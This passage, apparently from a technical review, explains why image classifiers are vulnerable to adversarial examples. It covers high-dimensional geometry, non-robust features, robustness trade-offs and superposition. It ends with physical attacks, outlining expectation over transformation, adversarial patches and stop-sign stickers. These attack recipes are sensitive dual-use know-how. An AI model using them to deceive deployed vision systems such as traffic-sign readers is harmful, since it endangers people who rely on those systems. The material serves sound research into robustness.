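The explanation lies in where the surface of such a sphere is. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whatever direction one calls north, nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and all its errors sit in a cap around the north pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else. The cap still has to reach down to a height of about 0.1 to cover 1% of the surface, and most points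 lie just below it. In general, Gilmer and colleagues proved that for a classifier with accuracy $p$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Cutting the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance.

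On this problem, any classifier with a small but nonzero error rate has errors near almost every point. One of Gilmer and colleagues' networks, which used squaring units suited to spheres, avoided this by reaching a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which produces a nearly perfect robust classifier on the same spheres from a modest amount of data.

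Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed even that escape for some problems. They considered images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and asked how tightly each class is packed. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where a density of 1 means that the class is spread evenly through the cube. For any classifier, and any class to which it assigns no more than half the cube, a random member of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

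$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The exponent here follows a correction from 2026. With $U = 1$ and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is small, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it 1.74. The result holds however many dimensions the cube has and however sophisticated the classifier is.

The bound depends heavily on $U$, however. If a class occupies a tiny part of the cube, $U$ is enormous and the bound drops below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is also weak for the L-infinity norm, which most tests use. At a budget of 8/255, it is negative even for a class spread evenly through the cube. It also assumes that the classifier must label every point and cannot answer "don't know".

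Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that images with more pixels are easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the allowed change grows in proportion. Networks trained in the ordinary way were still far easier to mislead on the enlarged digits, because of the training rather than the geometry. The researchers then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values, and found the photographs far easier to attack. They attributed this to the photographs' greater complexity, since photographs within a class vary more and so are less tightly packed.

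### Testing the theorems on real images

These theorems rely on most points of a high-dimensional blob being near its surface, so whether they apply to photographs depends on where photographs lie. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that they explain nothing if natural images sit at the centre, far from any boundary. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on real handwritten digits, where an ordinary network's error rate alone did not force it to be as fragile as it was. The network had a 0.7% error rate, and its errors lay at an average L2 distance of only 1.3 from the digits. A hypothetical set of errors that they constructed covered 1% of the digits, yet lay an average of 6.59 away.

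*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimated the volume of a box just large enough to hold each class of real images, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class filled about $e^{-0.80 \times 3072}$ of the cube of possible images, or one part in $10^{1067}$. The share shrank further at higher resolutions. For classes this compact, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing until the attacker changes each value by about half the full brightness range, whereas real attacks need changes of around 1% or less.

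The estimate probably understates the size of the classes, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues got enough images by flipping, cropping and filtering as few as 300 originals per class into at least 30,000 versions. But the gap between half the range and 1% is probably too wide for a corrected estimate to make the bound useful. For photographs like these, the theorem does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

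High resolution still seems to make attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and measured the mean squared change per value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. From the smallest size to the largest, the figure for the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on the food photographs, 15-fold on the seeds and 23-fold on the generated pictures. On the food photographs, the typical change fell from 4.5 steps out of 255 to 1.9.

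"Easier" here means a fainter change to each value. The total L2 length of the perturbation rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food photographs, but it was spread over 39 times as many values in the larger pictures. If the required length had stayed constant, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. If the larger pictures had been the smaller ones with every pixel repeated, the best achievable robustness would have implied no fall. The measured results lie between the two, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

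Some evidence suggests that a network's design alone can make it vulnerable to tiny changes. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, with random weights. They proved that for a given input, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step reverses the network's yes-or-no answer, and that the length of this step does not grow with the size of the input. The length of a typical image grows with the square root of its number of values, so the step becomes smaller relative to the image. For an image with 150,528 values, the step is about 0.26% of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

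Their proof is close to the linear account. The random network's output is unlikely to be large, its gradient is unlikely to be small, and the gradient barely changes over the distance needed to push the output through zero, so the network is almost linear over that distance. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a width that does not increase too much from one layer to the next, and smooth units instead of ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for ReLU but have not proved it. More importantly, an untrained network has not learned any correct answers that a small change could turn into errors. Networks may start out fragile, but training can clearly change that, as adversarial training does.

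Human vision is another problem for any claim that geometry alone makes adversarial examples inevitable. People look at the same photographs, with the same number of pixels, and are not fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. A theorem that covered every classifier of natural images at these perturbation sizes would also cover people. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system. People have withstood perturbations designed for networks, which is closer to surviving a transfer attack than a white-box one.

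### The images that a network confidently accepts

Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) focus on the images that a network assigns to a class, rather than on the dimension of the data or of the whole image space. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network classifies as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesise that this set extends in so many directions that it passes close to every image, including every photograph of a dog.

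They cannot list the set, so they sample it. They start from an image of pure random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", clip the values to the valid range, and stop as soon as confidence passes 90%. They repeat this from fresh noise up to a million times. To measure how many directions the samples occupy, they use the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

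where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest score 10. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions it gives only a lower bound, because accuracy would require far more samples than anyone can draw.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour measure was at least 500. The real photographs in a class scored about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, the network's figure was over 130,000 out of 150,528, against roughly 20 for photographs. CLIP, which matches images to captions, gave similar results. Even when Salvatore and colleagues required twice the match score that an ordinary photograph gets with a simple caption, the set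 of matching images filled most of the available dimensions, equally for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish. The samples look like noise to a person.

To connect dimension with fragility, they worked out a simplified case. Replace the set by a solid ellipsoid of dimension $d$, placed at random in a cube of dimension $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

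$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term arises because two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, and the ellipsoid cannot reduce that difference in the $D-d$ directions in which it does not extend. The second term covers the directions in which it does extend, where only the distance beyond its edge counts.

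For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues put it at about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, but the formula, which treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, gives about 11 with their radii. Both figures are much lower than 500 but still higher than in a real attack, where changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect but doesn't account for its size.

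Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets. As the sets' participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, the squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern, as did the results for a smaller group of ImageNet networks.

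The samples changed too. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse had ratios of 80, 133 and 140 and were recognisable as those animals.

### Cause or correlation

Salvatore and colleagues found that networks with lower-dimensional sets tend to be more robust, but this correlation does not establish their conclusion that adversarial examples will persist until networks' sets are as low-dimensional as people's. The networks differ in size, training data and training method, and the robust ones became robust largely by training on perturbed images. That training could lower the dimension and raise the robustness without either causing the other. The researchers note that nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension,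 which makes the correlation more striking, but it also means that nobody has tested how changing the dimension directly affects robustness.

The sampling method causes a further problem. A million images of pure random noise, generated without any network, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. This is probably because each sample starts as noise and stops changing at 90% confidence. A fragile network reaches that confidence after a tiny change, so its samples are still nearly the noise they started from. A robust network's samples have to change much more, and they acquire a common structure along the way. The participation ratio therefore largely measures how easily following the gradient changes the network's output. Robust accuracy measures nearly the same thing, so the two should correlate strongly.

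The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The figure of 10 to 20 is for collections of photographs, while the network's figure is for images produced by sampling that started from noise. If the sampling had started from photographs, a fragile network's samples would presumably have stayed close to them and scored far lower.

The noise samples show that an ordinary network will confidently call almost any noise image a cat after a small adjustment, which no person would do. The recognisable deer and dogs are also more than an effect of the method, because a network could in principle resist small changes without producing samples that look like anything. A more direct test would be to train a network, without showing it any perturbed images, to narrow the set of images it confidently assigns to a class, and then to attack it.

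## Patterns in the data that networks use and people do not see

A photograph of a cat shows ears and whiskers, but it may also contain faint patterns of texture that are common in cat photographs and that no person would notice. Training rewards a network only for giving the right label, whether it relies on the ears or the texture. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks learn these faint patterns because they predict the label, and that adversarial perturbations work by replacing the patterns of one class with those of another. If so, a network that labels a slightly altered photograph of a cat "deer" is responding to patterns that predict deer, although people cannot see them.

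### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions use a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

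It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful non-robust feature correlates with the correct class on unaltered images, but an attacker can alter the images to make the average correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

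*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attack with L2 budget ε lowers its usefulness, meaning its correlation with the label, by $\epsilon\|a\|/\sigma$. Here $\|a\|$ is the length of the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the sum across images, so the fragile features are those that vary little across natural images. For example, take a feature with weights of length 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and an attack budget of 0.5. If σ is 5, the attack lowers the correlation to 0.2, and the feature is robust. If σ is 0.5, the correlation falls to −0.7.

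### Removing the fragile patterns

Nobody can list a photograph's non-robust features and delete them. Ilyas and colleagues instead built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features on which a robust network relies. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on perturbed images, with an L2 budget of 0.5, so that it learns to ignore fragile patterns.
2. Take a training image, say of a cat, and record the network's activations in the last layer before the logits.
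3. Pick another training image at random and alter it over 1,000 gradient steps until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Label the result "cat", and do the same for every other training image.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores now comes from the randomly chosen image. That image's class is unrelated to the new label, so the pattern no longer helps to predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The table gives percentage accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images.

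| Training | Unaltered | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| On perturbed images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images matched to robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, images matched to ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it classified almost half the test images correctly under attacks with the smaller budget. Its training method was ordinary, so the usual vulnerability to attack must come partly from the data.

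The effect does not extend to much larger budgets. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and tested the network at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. Its robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on perturbed images. They also found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

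### Teaching a network with images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn to classify images from the fragile patterns alone. They attacked every training image with 100 steps of targeted PGD against an ordinary network, at an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and relabelled each image with the class the attack had targeted. In one version they chose the target classes at random. In another they shifted every class to the next on the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and dogs "frog". To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

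The researchers trained new networks only on these images and tested them on normal photographs with the correct labels. The second column of results is for ImageNet animals, sorted into nine broad groups.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet animals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

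Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. (The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because more than half of the original classes in that collection are breeds of dog.)

The results with shifted labels are stronger evidence, although the accuracy is lower. Every training image labelled "deer" visibly shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible content would call real cats deer. Across all classes, the network made this kind of error on only 16.2% of test images and gave the true label on 43.7%. When the researchers made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the true one 5.8%. Perturbations that fool an ordinary network therefore carry information about real deer, which a network can learn even from images that visibly show cats.

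### Why attacks transfer

These patterns help explain why an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another. Two networks trained on different photographs of the same kinds of object encounter the same faint patterns, and both learn them because the patterns improve accuracy. A perturbation that adds deer patterns to a photograph of a cat therefore affects both networks, even if their internal designs differ.

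Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the shifted-label images, which they had made with ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that scored highest on normal test photographs after this training. Five designs is a small sample, but a later experiment by a critic supports the same link.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make perturbations that contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran trained the target network and ten others of the same design. Each attack step pushed the target network towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with the resulting images, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

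| Result (%) | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| New network trained on the images gives the true label | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| New network trained on the images gives the shifted label | 40.4 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they target, but they do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes. The account by Ilyas and colleagues predicts that these two failures occur together. The experiment also shows that a network has a second kind of weakness, specific to its own weights.

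### Features or flaws

Nakkiran's work appeared in August 2019 as part of a discussion of the features paper in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. It included an example in which the data have no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to each value. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value could then flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

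Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both of Nakkiran's results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist and that standard attacks exploit them, so removing the flaws will not remove the vulnerability. Nakkiran's results do not contradict that claim. They had never meant to claim that flaws cannot cause adversarial examples, or that the dataset alone is to blame.

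The reply is less convincing on how much more networks rely on the fragile patterns than on the visible ones. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their network followed the hidden patterns more often than the visible ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. When Nakkiran repeated the test with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the network followed the visible patterns more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the hidden patterns led by 33.2% to 27.3%. The balance evidently depends on the attack and the details of training.

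Goh (2019) argued in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the random labels have a different problem, because a perturbation can also strengthen a robust feature slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling leaves the original feature uncorrelated with the new labels, but the attack moves it slightly towards them, and a network can learn from that change. Using only robust features, Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images and reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 tests, so a good part of the 63.3% may not come from hidden patterns. With shifted labels, the same method gave 6.81%, worse than guessing, because a change of 0.1 cannot outweigh a feature of size 1 that points to the original class. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the shifted labels partly for this reason.

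Goh also found a gap in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, although it contains no hidden pattern that predicts anything. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their theory permits such mixtures but replied that their experiment rules them out. An attack on a mixture would change only its useless part, and a network trained on the shifted labels would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class. The networks classified normal photographs successfully, which shows that the attack had changed something useful. There was still no definition that separated the two cases.

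Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. A large change suggests that the attack altered features that all the networks use, and almost no change suggests that it exploited a flaw in one network. When only small perturbations were allowed, a sizable share of successful attacks exploited flaws, but when larger ones were allowed, most exploited features. Training on perturbed images helped against both kinds of attack, especially those that exploited flaws.

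Small changes to an image also usually undid perturbations designed not to transfer. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to images perturbed by up to 16/255. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while the non-transferring ones kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the true label 85.7% of the time. An attacker who needs a perturbation to survive such changes therefore has to exploit features of the data.

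### Fragile patterns in unaltered images

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these features without relying on adversarial examples alone. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of the photographs, and the reverse was true for 4.3%. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group fell to 23.7%, which fits the idea that it had relied on patterns too fine for people to notice.

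Zhang and colleagues argue that such patterns misled the ordinary network on the 4.3% of images. A milder filter restored the correct answer on 31.8% of those images, but they had been selected because the network got them wrong, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise its accuracy from zero. The misleading detail was specific to its picture. When it was transplanted onto another photograph, the network gave that photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misclassified group, but others replaced them and the group stayed about the same size.

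Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found a use for features that people cannot recognise. They trained face-recognition networks to rely less on robust features, then tried to reconstruct faces from the weights. For one large network, the share of reconstructions that a separate network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%. The network still recognised faces accurately but was easier to attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical scans, where the features of robust networks correspond better to the anatomy.

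### What robustness costs

If the fragile patterns are useful, a network that ignores them should lose some accuracy. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which this loss is unavoidable. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label $y$ with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 centred on $\eta y$. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature says almost nothing, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift every value by 2η, or 0.06, can recentre all the weak features on the wrong side. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ then has robust accuracy of at most

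$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

If $p$ is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The theorem depends on the strong feature being imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only training on perturbed data produces it. Real networks do lose accuracy when trained to resist perturbations. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used correctly classifies 76.2% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, while versions trained to resist L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, 1 and 3 correctly classify 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8%.

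Robustness can also require more data. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues analysed two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, with the spread chosen so that one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The number of examples needed for a robust classifier, as summarised by Ilyas and colleagues, grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-pixel photograph. This result applies to L-infinity attacks on bell-curve data. For data with only two possible values per coordinate, Schmidt and colleagues found that a suitable nonlinear classifier does not need the extra examples. Ilyas and colleagues think the result follows naturally from their own account, because a learner that discards the fragile patterns gets less information from each image.

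A third drawback of robustness is the model size it requires. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that if a model with $p$ adjustable values fits $n$ noisy labels for $d$-dimensional inputs, its steepest slope is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. The slope measures how fast the output changes as the input moves, so small perturbations can change a steep model's output a lot. About $n$ adjustable values are enough to memorise the labels, but memorising them smoothly takes about $nd$, or roughly 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

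The proof assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model fits some of that noise, and that the data spread out much as a high-dimensional bell curve does. In Nakkiran's small example with black and white squares, the network likewise became fragile by memorising wrong labels. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, so the model size needed in practice may be much smaller. The theorem rules out smooth models below the required size, but it does not guarantee that larger models are robust.

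### More features than dimensions

A rival account puts the weakness in how networks store features rather than in which features they learn. Researchers often treat a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, however, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The measured strength of feature $j$ is then

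$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. On ordinary images few features are active and the sum is small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the apparent strength of "cat" rises by 0.5, although no cat feature has changed.

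*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension in very small networks, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to compress 100 inputs into 20 units and reconstruct them, and controlled how crowded the features were by varying how often the inputs were zero. More crowded networks were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Training the networks on perturbed inputs reduced the crowding.

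They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so they measured it indirectly in ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on robust versions of ResNet-18, which suggests less crowding. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But both accounts predict the smaller errors, because a network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer features to store and will be less crowded whether or not crowding made it fragile.

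In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more directly. In an artificial task, networks with as many hidden dimensions as classes yielded no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. In networks with fewer hidden dimensions than classes, the perturbations found by PGD closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between features. Whether attacks transferred between two networks depended on how similarly the networks had arranged their features. Transfer succeeded 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98% when correlations between inputs made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way.

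The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions. The overlaps between these representations predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. A strong penalty on large weights could restore the effect without a deliberate bottleneck, by reducing the number of dimensions the network effectively used. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

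### Whether the perturbations sway people

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because "non-robust" means fragile under changes that people consider small. This does not settle whether people are entirely unable to see the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. However, guessing a computer's mistake is a different task from making the same mistake.

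In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool networks also fool people. They computed the perturbations against ten networks, to which they had added a stage that imitates the blurring of the human retina, and changed pixel values by up to 32/255 of their range, which people can see. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the perturbation was designed to produce the wrong class than when the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, so the loss of image quality alone does not explain the errors. When the picture showed neither class, participants chose the perturbation's target class more often than the 50% expected by chance.

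In a 2023 study, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a photograph, with no time limit, and asked which was more cat-like. Neither version looked like a cat. People chose the one perturbed towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was much weaker than that of white-box attacks on ordinary networks, which almost always succeed, and a slight preference in a forced choice does not mean that anyone mistook the picture for a cat.

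## Stickers, patches and other attacks through a camera

An attacker who can edit an image file controls every value the network receives, but someone who wants to mislead a car or a security camera usually controls only an object in front of the lens. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties this creates. The camera's distance and angle vary, as do the light and the weather. The attacker cannot alter the background. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and the camera's sensor may not detect a perturbation as faint as those used on image files.

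### Photographs of printed images

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples survive printing and photography when the attack isn't adjusted for the camera. They printed altered photographs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight in front. Software cropped each picture to its original shape, and Inception v3 classified it. The table gives percentage accuracy at a budget of 16/255 on a random sample of 102 images for each attack.

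| Attack | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The simplest attack worked just as well after its images were printed and photographed, while the attack that was strongest on files lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. In separate tests on files, changes in brightness and contrast barely weakened the attacks, but blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

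The least-likely-class attack was less effective when the only images printed were those the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. Photographing the prints restored the right answer for 87.5% of these images, compared with 72.2% when the images were chosen at random.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the camera's effects part of the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered object that misleads the network on average over a whole range of views. With $x$ the original, $x'$ the altered version and $y_t$ the target class, the attacker maximises

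$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of light, drawn from a range $T$ that the attacker chooses. The distance $d$ measures how different the two versions look in colour, and λ sets how much that difference counts. For a solid object, the attacker computes the colours of its surface as follows:

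1. Pick 40 random views, each with its own camera distance, rotation, lighting, background and sensor noise, and with random colour errors to imitate the printer.
2. Render a picture of the object for each view.
3. Compute the gradient for each picture and trace it back to the surface colours. This is easy because every pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant.
4. Average the gradients and adjust the colours.
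5. Replace some or all of the views and repeat.

The averaging favours changes that mislead the network from nearly every angle, because a detail that works from only one angle doesn't help in most of the other pictures. These changes have to be larger, and their size increases with the range of views.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with colours computed to make Inception v3 classify the turtle as "rifle" and the baseball as "espresso", target classes they had picked at random. They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

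| Object | Target class (%) | Another wrong class (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

When the network did not classify the turtle as a "rifle", it often classified it as a "revolver" or a "holster". These were white-box attacks on a single network, and the method does not guarantee success for views outside the chosen range. But the experiment made it implausible that a change of viewpoint alone would protect a classifier.

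### A sticker that works in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over scenes as well as views. They looked for a patch $p$ that solves

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big],$$

where $A$ rotates and scales the patch by $t$ and pastes it into photograph $x$ at location $l$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. This attack has no ε. The patch may have any colours, and only its area is limited, so a defence built against faint changes may not help.

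In the best-known demonstration, a standard photograph classifier called VGG16 labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They think the attack exploits how people train classifiers. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was much less effective.

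VGG16 was one of the five networks used to compute the patch. The patch had some effect on another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

### The stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a change to a real stop sign that people would take for graffiti. They first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates it in the most vulnerable places, and then recomputed it for sticker-shaped areas there. Their attack minimises

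$$\lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big].$$

The mask $M$ confines the perturbation to the stickers, NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and $J$ is the loss for the target class $y^*$. The average runs over pictures $x_i$ of the sign, and $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers to match each picture. Athalye and colleagues used only simulated changes, but this method also uses real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, because simulation can miss physical effects.

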